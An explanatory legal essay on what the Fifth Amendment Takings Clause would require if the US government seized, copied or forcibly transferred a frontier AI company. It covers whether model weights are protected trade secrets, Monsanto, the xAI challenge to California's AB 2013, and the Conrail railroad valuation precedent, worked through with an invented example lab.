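# Just compensation for a US government takeover of a frontier AI company

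## What the Takings Clause requires and how a takeover could happen

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying just compensation, which is normally the property's market value on the date of the taking. If the United States took over a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time, the clause would determine whether the government owed the owners anything and how much. The federal government has never taken over such a company, so the law that would apply comes from disputes over coal mines, laundries, railroads, raisins and pesticide data.

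### The clause and its four elements

The Takings Clause reads, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." It has four elements (private property, a taking, public use and just compensation), and a dispute over an AI company could depend on any of them.

The Takings Clause protects more than land. The Supreme Court applied it to raisins in 2015 and has also extended it to contract rights, patents and trade secrets, according to Justia's *Just Compensation*, an annotation of the Fifth Amendment. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Company shares are also property. Model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, are a harder case because the government could copy the file and leave the owner with the original. Employees are not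 property, so a government that seized a developer could not stop its researchers from resigning.

The clause lets the government take private property but requires it to pay just compensation. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), traces this reading to *Kohl v. United States* (1875), in which the Supreme Court found in the text an implied assertion that "on making just compensation, it may be taken". An owner who objects to the seizure itself therefore needs another legal ground, usually that no statute authorized the officials to carry it out. In 1960, the Court described the clause's purpose as preventing the government from making a few owners bear costs that the public as a whole should bear.

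The government can end up paying compensation in two ways. In a direct condemnation, it goes to court to acquire the property and in effect concedes that it owes something. In an inverse condemnation, it acts first and the owner sues afterwards. Owners suing the United States this way usually do so under the Tucker Act, which allows claims for money in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award compensation but generally cannot issue an injunction, so after a sudden seizure, the owners of an AI company would probably spend the lawsuit arguing about price while the government ran the business.

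The public use requirement is a weak limit. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a Connecticut city could take private land and transfer it to another private party under an economic development plan. National defense or control over a dangerous technology would easily meet that standard. A forced transfer of one AI company to a favored competitor would be more open to challenge, because the *Kelo* majority warned that one-off transfers between private parties, outside an integrated plan, raise the suspicion of a private purpose.

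Merrill (2025), in *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, argues that the phrase was never a limit on the government's power to take property. Governments constantly take property without paying: they collect taxes and fines, confiscate cars used in crimes, seize adulterated food and pull down buildings to stop a fire. The Supreme Court treats most of these as exceptions grounded in history. Merrill would replace the exceptions with one principle, that the government owes compensation when it takes property to use as a building block in a public project. This is a proposal, not current doctrine, but the two approaches mostly agree for an AI company. Under both, an agency that took a model in order to run it would owe payment, while an agency that destroyed a model because it was dangerous might owe nothing.

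Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is forced to make the deal. Courts measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and they exclude value based on speculative uses of the property.

### Physical, regulatory and temporary takings

Whether owners receive anything will most likely depend on whether the government has "taken" property. The modern statement of the law is the Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and two growers sued. The Court held, six to three, that the state had taken their property.

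A physical taking occurs when the government appropriates, occupies or takes possession of property, whether for itself or for someone else. The government "must pay for what it takes", no matter how small the part or how good the reason. In a 1982 case the Court found a taking where New York had required landlords to accept cable television equipment that took up about one and a half cubic feet on the outside of each building.

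Courts are much more forgiving when the government restricts what owners may do with their own property. A restriction so severe that courts treat it as a taking is called a regulatory taking. Unless a rule wipes out all economic use of land, courts decide whether it is a taking by weighing its economic impact, its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. The test comes from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal in New York. The city had refused to let the owner build a 53-story office building on top of the station, and the Court awarded nothing, partly because the owner could still earn a reasonable return from the station as it stood. Merrill notes that zoning, rent control and the approval rules for new drugs have all survived claims of this kind. The drug rules are probably the closest existing parallel to a federal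 license for releasing AI models.

The form of the government's order does not settle which test applies. In the raisin case, an agricultural regulation made growers set aside part of their crop for the government. The Supreme Court still treated this as a physical taking, because growers had to hand over actual raisins. By that reasoning, an order forbidding a developer to release a model is a restriction on use, while an order sending federal staff into its data centers to run the model looks like possession. Some plausible orders fall in between. If the government required access to a model through the developer's own servers, it would obtain a valuable service, but the company would keep all its assets.

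When the government physically takes property, the length of the taking affects only how much it owes. It must pay even for a temporary taking, in which it possesses or uses property for a limited time and then returns it without ever acquiring title. Two mining cases from the Second World War show how much possession matters. The Supreme Court ordered compensation when the government seized and operated a coal mine. When the government ordered gold mines to stop work, the Court treated the order as a restriction on use, and the owners recovered nothing.

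### The forms a takeover could take

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, places outright seizure after a long series of milder controls, from mandatory reporting and licensing to priority access and government-directed use of computing capacity. The table sets out the main forms and what each would mean for payment.

| Form | What the government does | What it means for payment |
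|---|---|---|
| Negotiated purchase | Buys the company or its shares by agreement | The contract sets the price, and the owners have no takings claim |
| Permanent seizure | Takes title to the shares or the assets | Physical taking: fair market value on the date of taking |
| Seizure of control shares | Takes only the shares that carry voting power | The value of those shares, which may be far below that of the company |
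| Forced sale | Orders the owners to sell to another company | The buyer pays; owners may claim any shortfall if a court finds a taking |
| Temporary operation | Runs the company for a time and then returns it | Payment for the period of use, not for the whole company |
| Compelled supply | Orders the developer to serve the government first or on its terms | The price of the service; any further claim is uncertain |
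| Licensing control | Decides which models the developer may train or release | Usually nothing, unless the restriction amounts to a regulatory taking |
| Share stake by law | Requires the company to hand over shares, perhaps as a tax | Nothing if a court accepts that it is a tax; market value if not |
| Share stake by bargain | Asks for shares in return for grants, contracts or permits | The agreed terms, unless the bargain was an unconstitutional condition |

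An unconstitutional condition is a demand that someone give up a constitutional right in exchange for a government benefit or permit.

Several of these forms could follow one another. The Cairo Review predicts a staged escalation and regards hard nationalization as a crisis option, in part because a direct takeover would raise compensation questions that nobody could resolve quickly. That forecast is plausible, but the measures Washington is most likely to try, such as access arrangements, release restrictions and negotiated stakes, are also the ones for which owners have the weakest right to payment. A small example came in June 2026, when the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a reported method of getting around its safeguards. The restriction limited what Anthropic could do with its model but transferred nothing to the government, so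 a claim for lost revenue would have faced the forgiving test.

### Why the question arose in 2026

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute for directing private industry, if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The company had refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. By the end of the week, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, Lawfare reported. A federal judge in Northern California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, but a federal appeals court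 upheld the designation in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The threat matters more for compensation than the designation does, because an order under the Act could have forced Anthropic to supply its technology on terms it had rejected.

Proposals for public ownership followed in June. Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50% of the stock of major AI companies through what he called a one-time tax. The law professor Ilya Somin replied in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that calling it a tax changed nothing and that the plan was plain confiscation. President Trump also wanted stakes, but through negotiation. He planned to discuss the idea with the heads of AI companies, and OpenAI was reportedly talking about giving up 5%,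 according to Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026) reports that by November the administration had acquired stakes in 40 companies, starting with 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

In November, Porcaro (2026) suggested in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might take only Anthropic's special controlling shares, which carry votes but no claim on profits, and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in its public offering. Porcaro thinks such a seizure is unlikely in the near term, and a court might well distrust it.

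### The example lab

An invented lab with round numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow, because real developers have complicated structures and prices that change from week to week. The lab has 1 billion shares, which last traded at $500 each, for a total of $500 billion. It takes in $40 billion of revenue a year and spends $52 billion, for an annual operating loss of $12 billion.

A nonprofit owns 26% of the shares and alone appoints the board. The model for this arrangement is OpenAI, whose nonprofit has the same stake and the same power, as Porcaro describes. At the last price, the nonprofit's 260 million shares are worth $130 billion and the other holders' 740 million shares are worth $370 billion.

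Suppose a court accepted $500 a share as fair market value. Seizing the whole company would cost the government $500 billion. A transfer of half the stock, modeled on the Sanders plan, would move shares worth $250 billion, and a 5% stake would be worth $25 billion. Taking only the nonprofit's holding would cost $130 billion, and if the right to appoint the board passed with the shares, the government would control the entire company for about a quarter of its price. A licensing rule that cut the share price by 40% would cost the owners $200 billion, and they might recover none of it.

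However, a court might not accept $500. The last trade shows what one buyer paid for some of the shares, which may differ from what a buyer would pay for all of them. And because the lab loses money, the price depends on the future profits investors expect.

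## Whether model weights and trade secrets are protected property

The Constitution does not define "private property", so courts look to other law, usually state law, to decide what a company owned before the government acted. The table applies that approach to a frontier AI developer's assets.

| Asset | Does the clause protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and buildings | Yes | They are ordinary tangible property |
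| Data center leases | Yes | A lease is a right to possess property for a time |
| Contracts | Yes, within limits | The government pays if it takes over a contract, but usually not if its actions only make the contract worthless |
| Model weights | Probably | They are trade secrets as long as the developer keeps them secret |
| Training methods | Probably | They are trade secrets on the same condition |
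| Training data | In part | The selection and processing can be secret, but the developer does not own public web pages or other people's works |
| Source code | Probably | Secrecy protects it, and copyright covers the parts that people wrote |
| Patents | Uncertain | Courts have pointed in different directions |
| Staff know-how | Mostly not | General skill belongs to the employee |

The limit on contracts comes from a First World War dispute. The government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire 1918 output of steel plate, which left a customer, the Omnia Commercial Company, with a useless contract to buy plate below the market price. The Supreme Court awarded Omnia nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Businesses that rely on an AI developer's models could also receive nothing if a seizure cut off their service.

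A seizure would capture a company's know-how less well than its other assets. The company still owns a specific secret that an engineer remembers, but companies find it hard to prove that a departing engineer passed one on. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly acquiring its secrets by hiring its engineers. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from those engineers, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI appealed in August, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). An agency that simply hired a developer's researchers would probably owe the developer nothing.

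### Why weights depend on trade secrecy

Copyright requires a human author. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) argues that model weights fail this requirement because a mathematical process sets them, even though people write the training code. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of what AI models produce, which suggests that copyright may not protect AI-written code either. Musser cites no court decision about weights, and a developer could argue that its engineers' choices shaped them. But it would be risky to rest a claim worth hundreds of billions of dollars on that argument.

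Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application, not abstract ideas such as the description of a new algorithm. Musser argues that most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power, good management and accumulated know-how, none of which meets these requirements. A patent also requires the owner to publish the invention, which few developers would want to do with their best methods.

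The remaining form of protection is trade secrecy. Weights have economic value because competitors cannot run them, and developers take care to keep them secret. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes examples of such precautions for training data. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets their roles require, access expires when a project no longer needs it, and the company runs simulated break-ins.

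Trade secret protection is easily lost, however. It ends when the information becomes public, so a developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download has no trade secret in them for the government to take. Competitors may also work out a secret by lawful means. With distillation, a competitor can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one using only the larger model's inputs and outputs. The easier this is, the less the secrecy of the original weights is worth.

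Whether the Takings Clause covers patents is less clear than it once seemed. The Supreme Court's 2015 raisin decision quoted with approval an 1882 statement that the government cannot use a patented invention without paying. But in *Zoltek v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes. It reopened the case in 2012 and decided it under a statute, without ruling on the constitutional question. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" that the executive branch may cancel in some circumstances, but cautioned that it was not placing them outside the clause. The uncertainty may matter little to an AI developer, because a federal statute already lets patent owners sue for payment when the government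 uses their inventions.

### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The Supreme Court has decided only one case about the taking of a trade secret, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing data on health, safety and the environment. It objected to the EPA's power to consider those data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, which spared the competitor the research, and to disclose much of the data to the public. A district court found that the scheme gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense" and blocked it.

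The U.S. Supreme Court first considered whether the data were property. Monsanto had its headquarters in Missouri, where the law treated trade secrets as property. The Court added that, like other property, a trade secret can be sold or placed in a trust, and passes to the trustee if its owner goes bankrupt. The EPA argued that the federal pesticide statute displaced any rights Missouri had granted. The Court rejected this argument because the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality" if Congress could cancel property rights that way. The Court would probably respond the same way to a statute declaring that nobody can own the weights of existing models.

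Whether the government had taken the property depended on Monsanto's reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what the company could fairly have counted on when it submitted the data. Two changes to the pesticide statute had created three periods, and the Court reached a different result for one of them.

Before October 22, 1972, the statute did not say what the EPA could do with safety data. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without authorization, but the Court did not regard that as a guarantee of confidentiality. The public had long worried about pesticides and the government had long regulated them, so Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might one day favor disclosure. The EPA could therefore use or publish these data without paying. Justice O'Connor did not join this part of the opinion.

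From October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978, companies could mark data they submitted to the EPA as trade secrets. The statute barred the EPA from publishing the marked data, or from considering it when reviewing another company's application, without the owner's consent. This "explicit governmental guarantee" gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy, and breaking the guarantee could be a taking.

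A new version of the statute took effect on October 1, 1978. It gave a company ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. Later applicants could then rely on the data if they offered to pay, but the duty to pay ended fifteen years after the original submission. The EPA could release most health and safety data to the public. Monsanto knew this and kept submitting data because it wanted the registrations, so the Court found no taking of data submitted under these terms. How far the government can extend that reasoning by attaching conditions to licenses is more a question of bargaining and pressure than of property.

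Even for the middle period, the Court did not order the government to pay. Monsanto would first have to show that it had submitted the data between those dates and marked them as secret, that they were trade secrets under Missouri law, and that the EPA's use broke the statutory promise. It would also have to show that arbitration under the statute had failed to make up the lost market value, and no arbitration had yet taken place. The Court also lifted the district court's order, because Monsanto could sue for money afterwards.

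Monsanto chose to give its data to the government in return for permission to sell pesticides. A developer would have made no such choice if federal agents copied model weights from its servers, so the reasoning that defeated Monsanto's claims for the first and third periods would be hard to apply. *Monsanto* is a closer guide when a developer hands over weights voluntarily, for example for federal safety testing. The developer's claim could then depend on whether the testing agreement promised secrecy and limited how the agency could use the weights.

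### Disclosure laws after Monsanto

Few companies have brought claims like Monsanto's since 1984. According to Musser, only one court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, did so in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which concerned a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. Two judges voted to strike it down, but for different reasons.

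One judge thought that publishing a trade secret eliminates the whole property right, so the law was a per se taking, meaning a taking regardless of the state's reasons. The other judge would have applied the rule about total loss of value only to land. He instead used the balancing test from the Grand Central case, which lets a state defend itself by pointing to a strong public benefit, and concluded that Massachusetts had not shown enough benefit to pass. The decision required "more than a possible beneficial effect" before a state could destroy valuable secrets, a passage xAI later quoted.

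The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has since been less protective. An Oregon law required drug manufacturers to report their costs and prices, and it allowed the state to publish even trade secrets when the public interest required it. Oregon had never used that power when the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, challenged it. The Ninth Circuit held in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) that none of the factors in the balancing test supported PhRMA's claim. It also declined to treat publication as a per se taking, according to the summary of the ruling that PhRMA (2026) filed with the Supreme Court. In its petition to that Court, PhRMA argued that the ruling would prevent drug manufacturers from ever bringing a takings claim over their trade secrets.

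Neither appeals court's ruling would bind the Federal Circuit, which would hear the appeal in a dispute over a federal takeover.

### xAI's challenge to California

The first major test of these ideas for AI began on December 29, 2025, when xAI sued to block California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. The law applies to models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it.

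xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, were trade secrets. Its main theory was a per se taking. The Supreme Court had found a taking in *Cedar Point* because California's rule on union organizers took away the growers' right to exclude. xAI reasoned that a trade secret consists of little except the right to keep others out, so forced publication takes all of it. As a fallback, the company argued that it began investing in its data in early 2023, a year before a legislator introduced the bill, and could not have expected to lose its secrets.

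Two commentaries published in January 2026 doubted that xAI would win. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of no company that had won on a per se theory for trade secrets, and added that a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. He also argued that the rules for AI were so new in 2023 that no company could reasonably assume regulation would not follow. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which makes it harder to argue that compliance reveals anything valuable. He added that the law's application back to 2022 could strengthen xAI's claim. California can present disclosure as a condition of doing business there, but Hattingh saw a weakness in that position because developers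 cannot now opt out of a condition attached to services they have already provided.

The district court refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The judge accepted that, hypothetically, datasets and details about them "could be trade secrets" (order quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But xAI had described its secrets too abstractly for him to find that it was likely to win, and he criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

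xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in force, and the district court has paused its own proceedings. California argues that xAI still has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. The appeals court could accept that argument and never reach the question of whether information about training is constitutional property.

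The weakness in xAI's case would matter much less in a takeover, because the developer could point to the exact model files the government had seized or copied. It would not need to guess how much detail a vague statute required.

### The argument over information as property

Scholars divided over *Monsanto*, as Musser describes, and still disagree about whether the Constitution should protect information as property. Supporters argue that a company that spends billions on research will spend less if the government can give the results to others without compensating it. They add that people buy, sell and inherit rights in information as they do rights in land. If the Takings Clause protected only tangible things, the government could take the most valuable part of an AI developer and owe compensation only for physical property such as buildings.

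Critics reply that information differs from land because many people can use it at once without using it up. Trade-secret law traditionally punishes theft and broken confidences but lets competitors discover the same information independently. A constitutional right to payment could therefore give a company more protection against the public than it has against its competitors. Some scholars also worry that as trade-secret law grows stronger, the Takings Clause will obstruct laws that make companies disclose information about their products. *Monsanto* cited a 1919 decision holding that a manufacturer's right to keep its processes secret is subject to a state's power to require honest descriptions of products.

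Another objection is that if owners can expect only what the law promises, the government can avoid paying by promising nothing. xAI answered with *Tyler v. Hennepin County*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision which said that a government may not avoid payment by abolishing a property right that it recognizes everywhere else. That answer is good for weights that already exist, since state and federal law both protect trade secrets against everyone else. It is weaker for models that a developer trains after Congress has announced new rules.

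The critics' best arguments concern disclosure rules that inform or protect the public. These arguments are weaker when an agency takes a model for its own use, because the government is then acquiring an asset that it would otherwise have to buy or build.

### If the government copies the weights

If federal agents copy the example lab's weights and leave the original file in place, the lab can still serve its customers and train new versions. But it has lost exclusivity, the ability to decide who else may run the model.

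*Monsanto* strongly suggests that this loss can be a taking. After the EPA used Monsanto's data, the company could still use them to develop products and register pesticides abroad, but the U.S. Supreme Court called that "irrelevant" because a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors. Once others may use the secret, the owner has lost its property interest. The Court was thinking of use by competitors, however, so the strength of the lab's claim would depend on what the government did with the copy.

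The lab would have the strongest claim if the government gave the weights to a competitor. This is close to what happened in *Monsanto*, where later applicants benefited from data they had not paid for. The competitor could use the weights without knowing how the lab had trained the model. If news of the transfer cut the example lab's shares from $500 to $300, the owners would have lost $200 billion. They would have a serious claim to most of that loss, whereas they might receive nothing if a licensing rule caused the same fall. A court would still have to separate the effect of the transfer from everything else that moves share prices.

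Publishing the weights would do more damage, since every competitor in the world could run the model, but the legal theory is less settled. Hattingh observes that publishing a secret destroys it without transferring it to anyone, which makes it an awkward fit for rules about the government seizing things. The judges in *Philip Morris* disagreed on this point. *Monsanto* helps the owner because the Court repeated an older principle that what counts is "the deprivation of the former owner" and not what the government gains. If an agency published a developer's weights without a strong safety reason, the developer would probably win. Few such reasons are likely, since publication would also give the model to foreign governments and criminals.

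Secret use inside the government is the hardest case. If an agency ran the copied model on its own servers and kept it there, the lab's secret would remain secret and no competitor would have been helped. *Monsanto* offers little guidance because, when the Court said that the Trade Secrets Act gave no assurance against internal agency use, it was discussing data that Monsanto had submitted voluntarily and that the EPA used to assess other companies' applications. But an agency that runs a model without permission has taken the right to exclude, which *Cedar Point* treats as one of the most important rights an owner has. A court should probably find a taking if the agency used the copy in place of a service it would otherwise have bought.

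The compensation might still be small, because courts measure what the owner lost. Suppose federal agencies had been paying the example lab $1 billion of its $40 billion annual revenue and canceled their contracts after copying the weights. The lab's direct loss would be at most $1 billion a year, minus what it saved by no longer serving them. If the agencies had never been customers, the lab would first have to prove that they would have bought a license and at what price. If the government only stored the weights or tested them for dangerous abilities, the direct loss could be close to zero.

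The lab's best reply would be that the government's having a copy makes the original worth less even if nobody misuses it. Contractors and employees would have access to the file, spies would have another place to steal it from, and a later administration could decide to share it. Anyone buying the lab would offer less because of those risks. To recover the difference, the lab would need evidence of its size.

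## Permanent seizure and forced transfer to a new owner

If the government permanently took a whole AI company instead of copying a file, the owners would have little trouble proving a taking. The dispute would mostly be about the price, which depends partly on whether the government took the company's assets or its shares. Congress could also transfer the company to a new private owner, as it did with the northeastern railroads in the 1970s, or make the owners find a buyer, as it did with TikTok in 2024.

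### Taking the assets or taking the shares

In an asset seizure, the government takes title to things the company owns, such as its chips, leases, source code and model weights. The company still exists, but it has little left except its debts and a claim for compensation. The government pays the company, which must pay its lenders before its shareholders receive anything.

The government can choose which contracts to take over. The company may be unable to perform the rest, and its customers would probably have no claim against the government, as in *Omnia*. Employees would still work for the old company, so an agency that wanted them would have to offer them new jobs. Their stock options would be worth only their share of any compensation left after the company paid its debts.

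Lawsuits against the company also stay with it after the transfer unless Congress provides otherwise. Years after Penn Central gave up its railroad, the government sought pollution cleanup costs from it. The settlement over the railroad's price did not bar those claims, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Penn Cent. Corp. v. United States*. An AI developer could similarly lose its business and still have to defend copyright suits over its training data.

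In a share seizure, the government replaces the shareholders, and the company keeps its assets, debts, contracts, staff and lawsuits. Some lenders and customers could still withdraw, because loan agreements and large contracts often allow this if the company changes hands. The government pays the shareholders directly. It could also try to take only the shares that carry control, which raises separate questions about who is paid.

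In principle, taking the lab's assets costs the government the same as taking its shares. Suppose, for this comparison only, that the example lab owes lenders $50 billion and its shares are worth $500 billion, so the whole business is worth $550 billion. The government would pay the lab $550 billion for the assets, and $50 billion of that would go to lenders. If it took the shares instead, it would pay $500 billion and own a company that still owed the $50 billion. A government that wanted the models to keep running without interruption would probably prefer the shares.

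### Leaving the owners a share of the proceeds

The government might try to reduce what it owes by leaving the owners something, such as a right to part of the company's future profits. The raisin case limits how much this would help. The raisin program aimed to raise prices by limiting supply. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) explains that the government sold the raisins it collected or gave them away, and returned any profit to the growers. When the Horne family did not comply, the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus a penalty.

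The Ninth Circuit had found no taking, reasoning that the Takings Clause protects personal property less than land and that the growers had not lost everything because they kept an interest in any net proceeds. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the proceeds count toward the compensation the growers have received, but the government has still taken the raisins.

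Suppose the government seized the example lab's assets and gave the owners certificates for a tenth of its future profits. If the certificates were worth $50 billion on the date of the taking, the government would still owe $450 billion.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight justices joined the part of the opinion that found a taking, but only five joined all of it, according to Willamette Law Online. The other three wanted a lower court to consider whether the program had already compensated the growers by raising the price of the raisins they kept. The majority refused to deduct that increase. A government that took half of an AI company would therefore struggle to argue that it owed less because federal backing had made the other half more valuable.

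### The Conrail transfer

The creation of Conrail is the closest American precedent for forcibly transferring a large business's assets to a new company. By the early 1970s, eight major railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were in bankruptcy. The largest, Penn Central, served 55% of the country's manufacturing plants. Ordinary bankruptcy law offered no way to merge the failing lines into one system or to provide the federal money it would need.

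Congress responded with the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973. The Supreme Court's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974) describes how it was meant to work:

1. A new government corporation, the United States Railway Association, would choose which lines to keep. Its plan took effect unless either house of Congress rejected it within 60 days.
2. A Special Court of three federal judges would then order the bankruptcy trustees to transfer the chosen property to the Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail, a new for-profit company.
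3. In return, the trustees would receive Conrail securities and up to $500 million of government-backed bonds.
4. Only after the transfer would the Special Court decide whether this was a fair price. It could order Conrail to pay more, but it could not enter a judgment against the United States.

Until the plan took effect, the railroads could not abandon a line without the association's consent, even if the line was losing money.

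Penn Central's major creditors and its only shareholder argued that the Act took their property in two ways. The "conveyance taking" was the transfer itself, because they would be paid in stock in an unproven company, which might be worth less than the railroad. The "erosion taking" was the forced operation of the railroad before the transfer, because each month of losses left less to pay them with. A lower court accepted the erosion argument and blocked parts of the Act, believing that Congress had capped federal spending and so left the owners no way to sue for more.

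The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in December 1974. It held that the Act had not withdrawn the owners' right to sue the United States under the Tucker Act. If the securities turned out to be worth less than the Constitution required, the owners could sue for the difference in cash, and they could also sue for erosion. The transfer could therefore go ahead before anyone knew the price, even though all parties agreed that it would be practically irreversible.

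The owners also objected to payment in securities. The Supreme Court said it had never held that only cash was adequate compensation, and it called it "extremely questionable" that the government would have to pay the entire value in cash. But it did not decide that point. It upheld the Act as a bankruptcy law, and creditors in bankruptcy often receive securities in the reorganized company.

The property changed hands on April 1, 1976. Two months earlier, Congress had improved the owners' package by replacing the bonds with "certificates of value". The government guaranteed these certificates, which paid 8% interest a year and had to be redeemed by the end of 1987. They were meant to make up the difference if the Conrail stock was worth too little.

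### What the railroads were worth

The Special Court still had to set a price for the property. The government argued that the owners had lost only the chance to close the railroads and sell them, as scrap or to other operators. The owners replied that the railroads were essential to the country, so the price should reflect the cost of rebuilding them or what the United States would have paid for them.

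Friendly (1977), in *In re the Valuation Proceedings under Sections 303(c) & 306*, mostly agreed with the government. As the Special Court's presiding judge, he wrote that the usual rule would give the owners the higher of scrap value and the price that buyers other than the United States would have paid. Those buyers could include states, cities and profitable railroads. He excluded the United States because the point of condemnation is to stop owners from charging the public for its own need. He also refused to consider the cost of rebuilding the railroads, which he thought was impossible to calculate and far more than the owners could have obtained.

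Going-concern value, the value of a working business above that of its separate assets, mattered little because the owners described the railroads as hopeless. The owners relied on a New York decision that had awarded going-concern value to a bus company whose profits disappeared after the city refused to raise fares. Friendly declined to follow that decision, writing that businesses "take their chances on what government may do" when it regulates them or helps their competitors.

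However, Friendly distrusted the result this approach was producing. The government's 1976 estimate was $685 million for 19,000 miles of railway, including terminals and the owners' equity in rolling stock, and he called it "incredible". He warned that if the market evidence produced a manifestly unfair figure, the court might also consider what the owners had originally spent, minus depreciation.

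A companion ruling, the Special Court's *Matter of Valuation Proceedings Under §§ 303(c) & 306* (1977), dealt with erosion. It held that the railroads were entitled to stop operating, but only after a reasonable period to get permission. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (1980), a White House briefing for President Carter, the ruling left Penn Central free to try to prove that its losses had gone beyond those of such a period, but made a large award unlikely.

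By then, the government was spending about $20 million a year on the litigation. Its lawyers thought the Special Court would more likely than not value Penn Central's property above $1.5 billion, so the Attorney General authorized a settlement up to that amount, with nothing for erosion. Penn Central was unlikely to accept less than about $1.36 billion, which it needed to redeem all the securities it had issued in its own reorganization. The two sides settled at $1.46 billion and announced the deal on November 17, 1980, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 Briefing for President Carter on the Proposed Penn Central Settlement*. That amount was the value as of April 1976, and interest on the certificates brings it to about $2.1 billion.

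The estimates had differed enormously, partly because they measured different things.

| Amount | What it measured |
|---|---|
| $500 million | The government's initial value for the property Penn Central transferred |
| $685 million | The government's 1976 estimate for the property of all the railroads |
| $1.46 billion | The settlement for Penn Central's transferred property, before interest |
| $3.6 billion | The book value of everything Penn Central owned at the end of 1975 |
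| $12 billion | Penn Central's initial demand for the transferred property |
| $13 billion | Penn Central's 1970 estimate of the cost of rebuilding everything it owned, less depreciation |

By 1980 Conrail's stock was worthless, so without the government-guaranteed certificates the owners would have had to sue for almost everything they were owed. Penn Central agreed to hand over its shares as part of the settlement. The compensation was much less than the cost of keeping the trains running. Congress later found in a statute that the government had invested more than $7 billion in rail service in the region.

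### How far Conrail applies to an AI developer

The procedure would carry over best to an AI company. Congress could transfer the company first and let a court set the price years later. If the statute did not mention the Tucker Act, the owners could still sue under that act for any shortfall. Congress could also propose a figure, but a court would ultimately decide whether it was enough.

The government's power to pay in securities is less certain. The Supreme Court approved such payment under Congress's power over bankruptcy, but most AI developers are not bankrupt. Friendly extended the ruling to some railroads that were not bankrupt, but leases or ownership tied them to the bankrupt systems, and most could not have run alone. An independent, solvent developer has no such connection. A court would probably still accept Treasury bonds, which owners can sell at a known price. Stock in the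 seized company would be much harder to defend, because its value would depend on how the government chose to run the business.

The government would probably also cite Conrail to argue for a low price, since the example lab loses $12 billion a year. This argument is weak as long as investors will pay $500 a share. Friendly's rule gives owners the price that other buyers would pay, and buyers of a leading AI lab would be bidding for a working business and its prospects. The railroads had no comparable bidders. If investors stopped funding the lab and it was about to run out of cash, Conrail would be a much closer precedent, and the price might fall toward what the lab's chips and weights would sell for.

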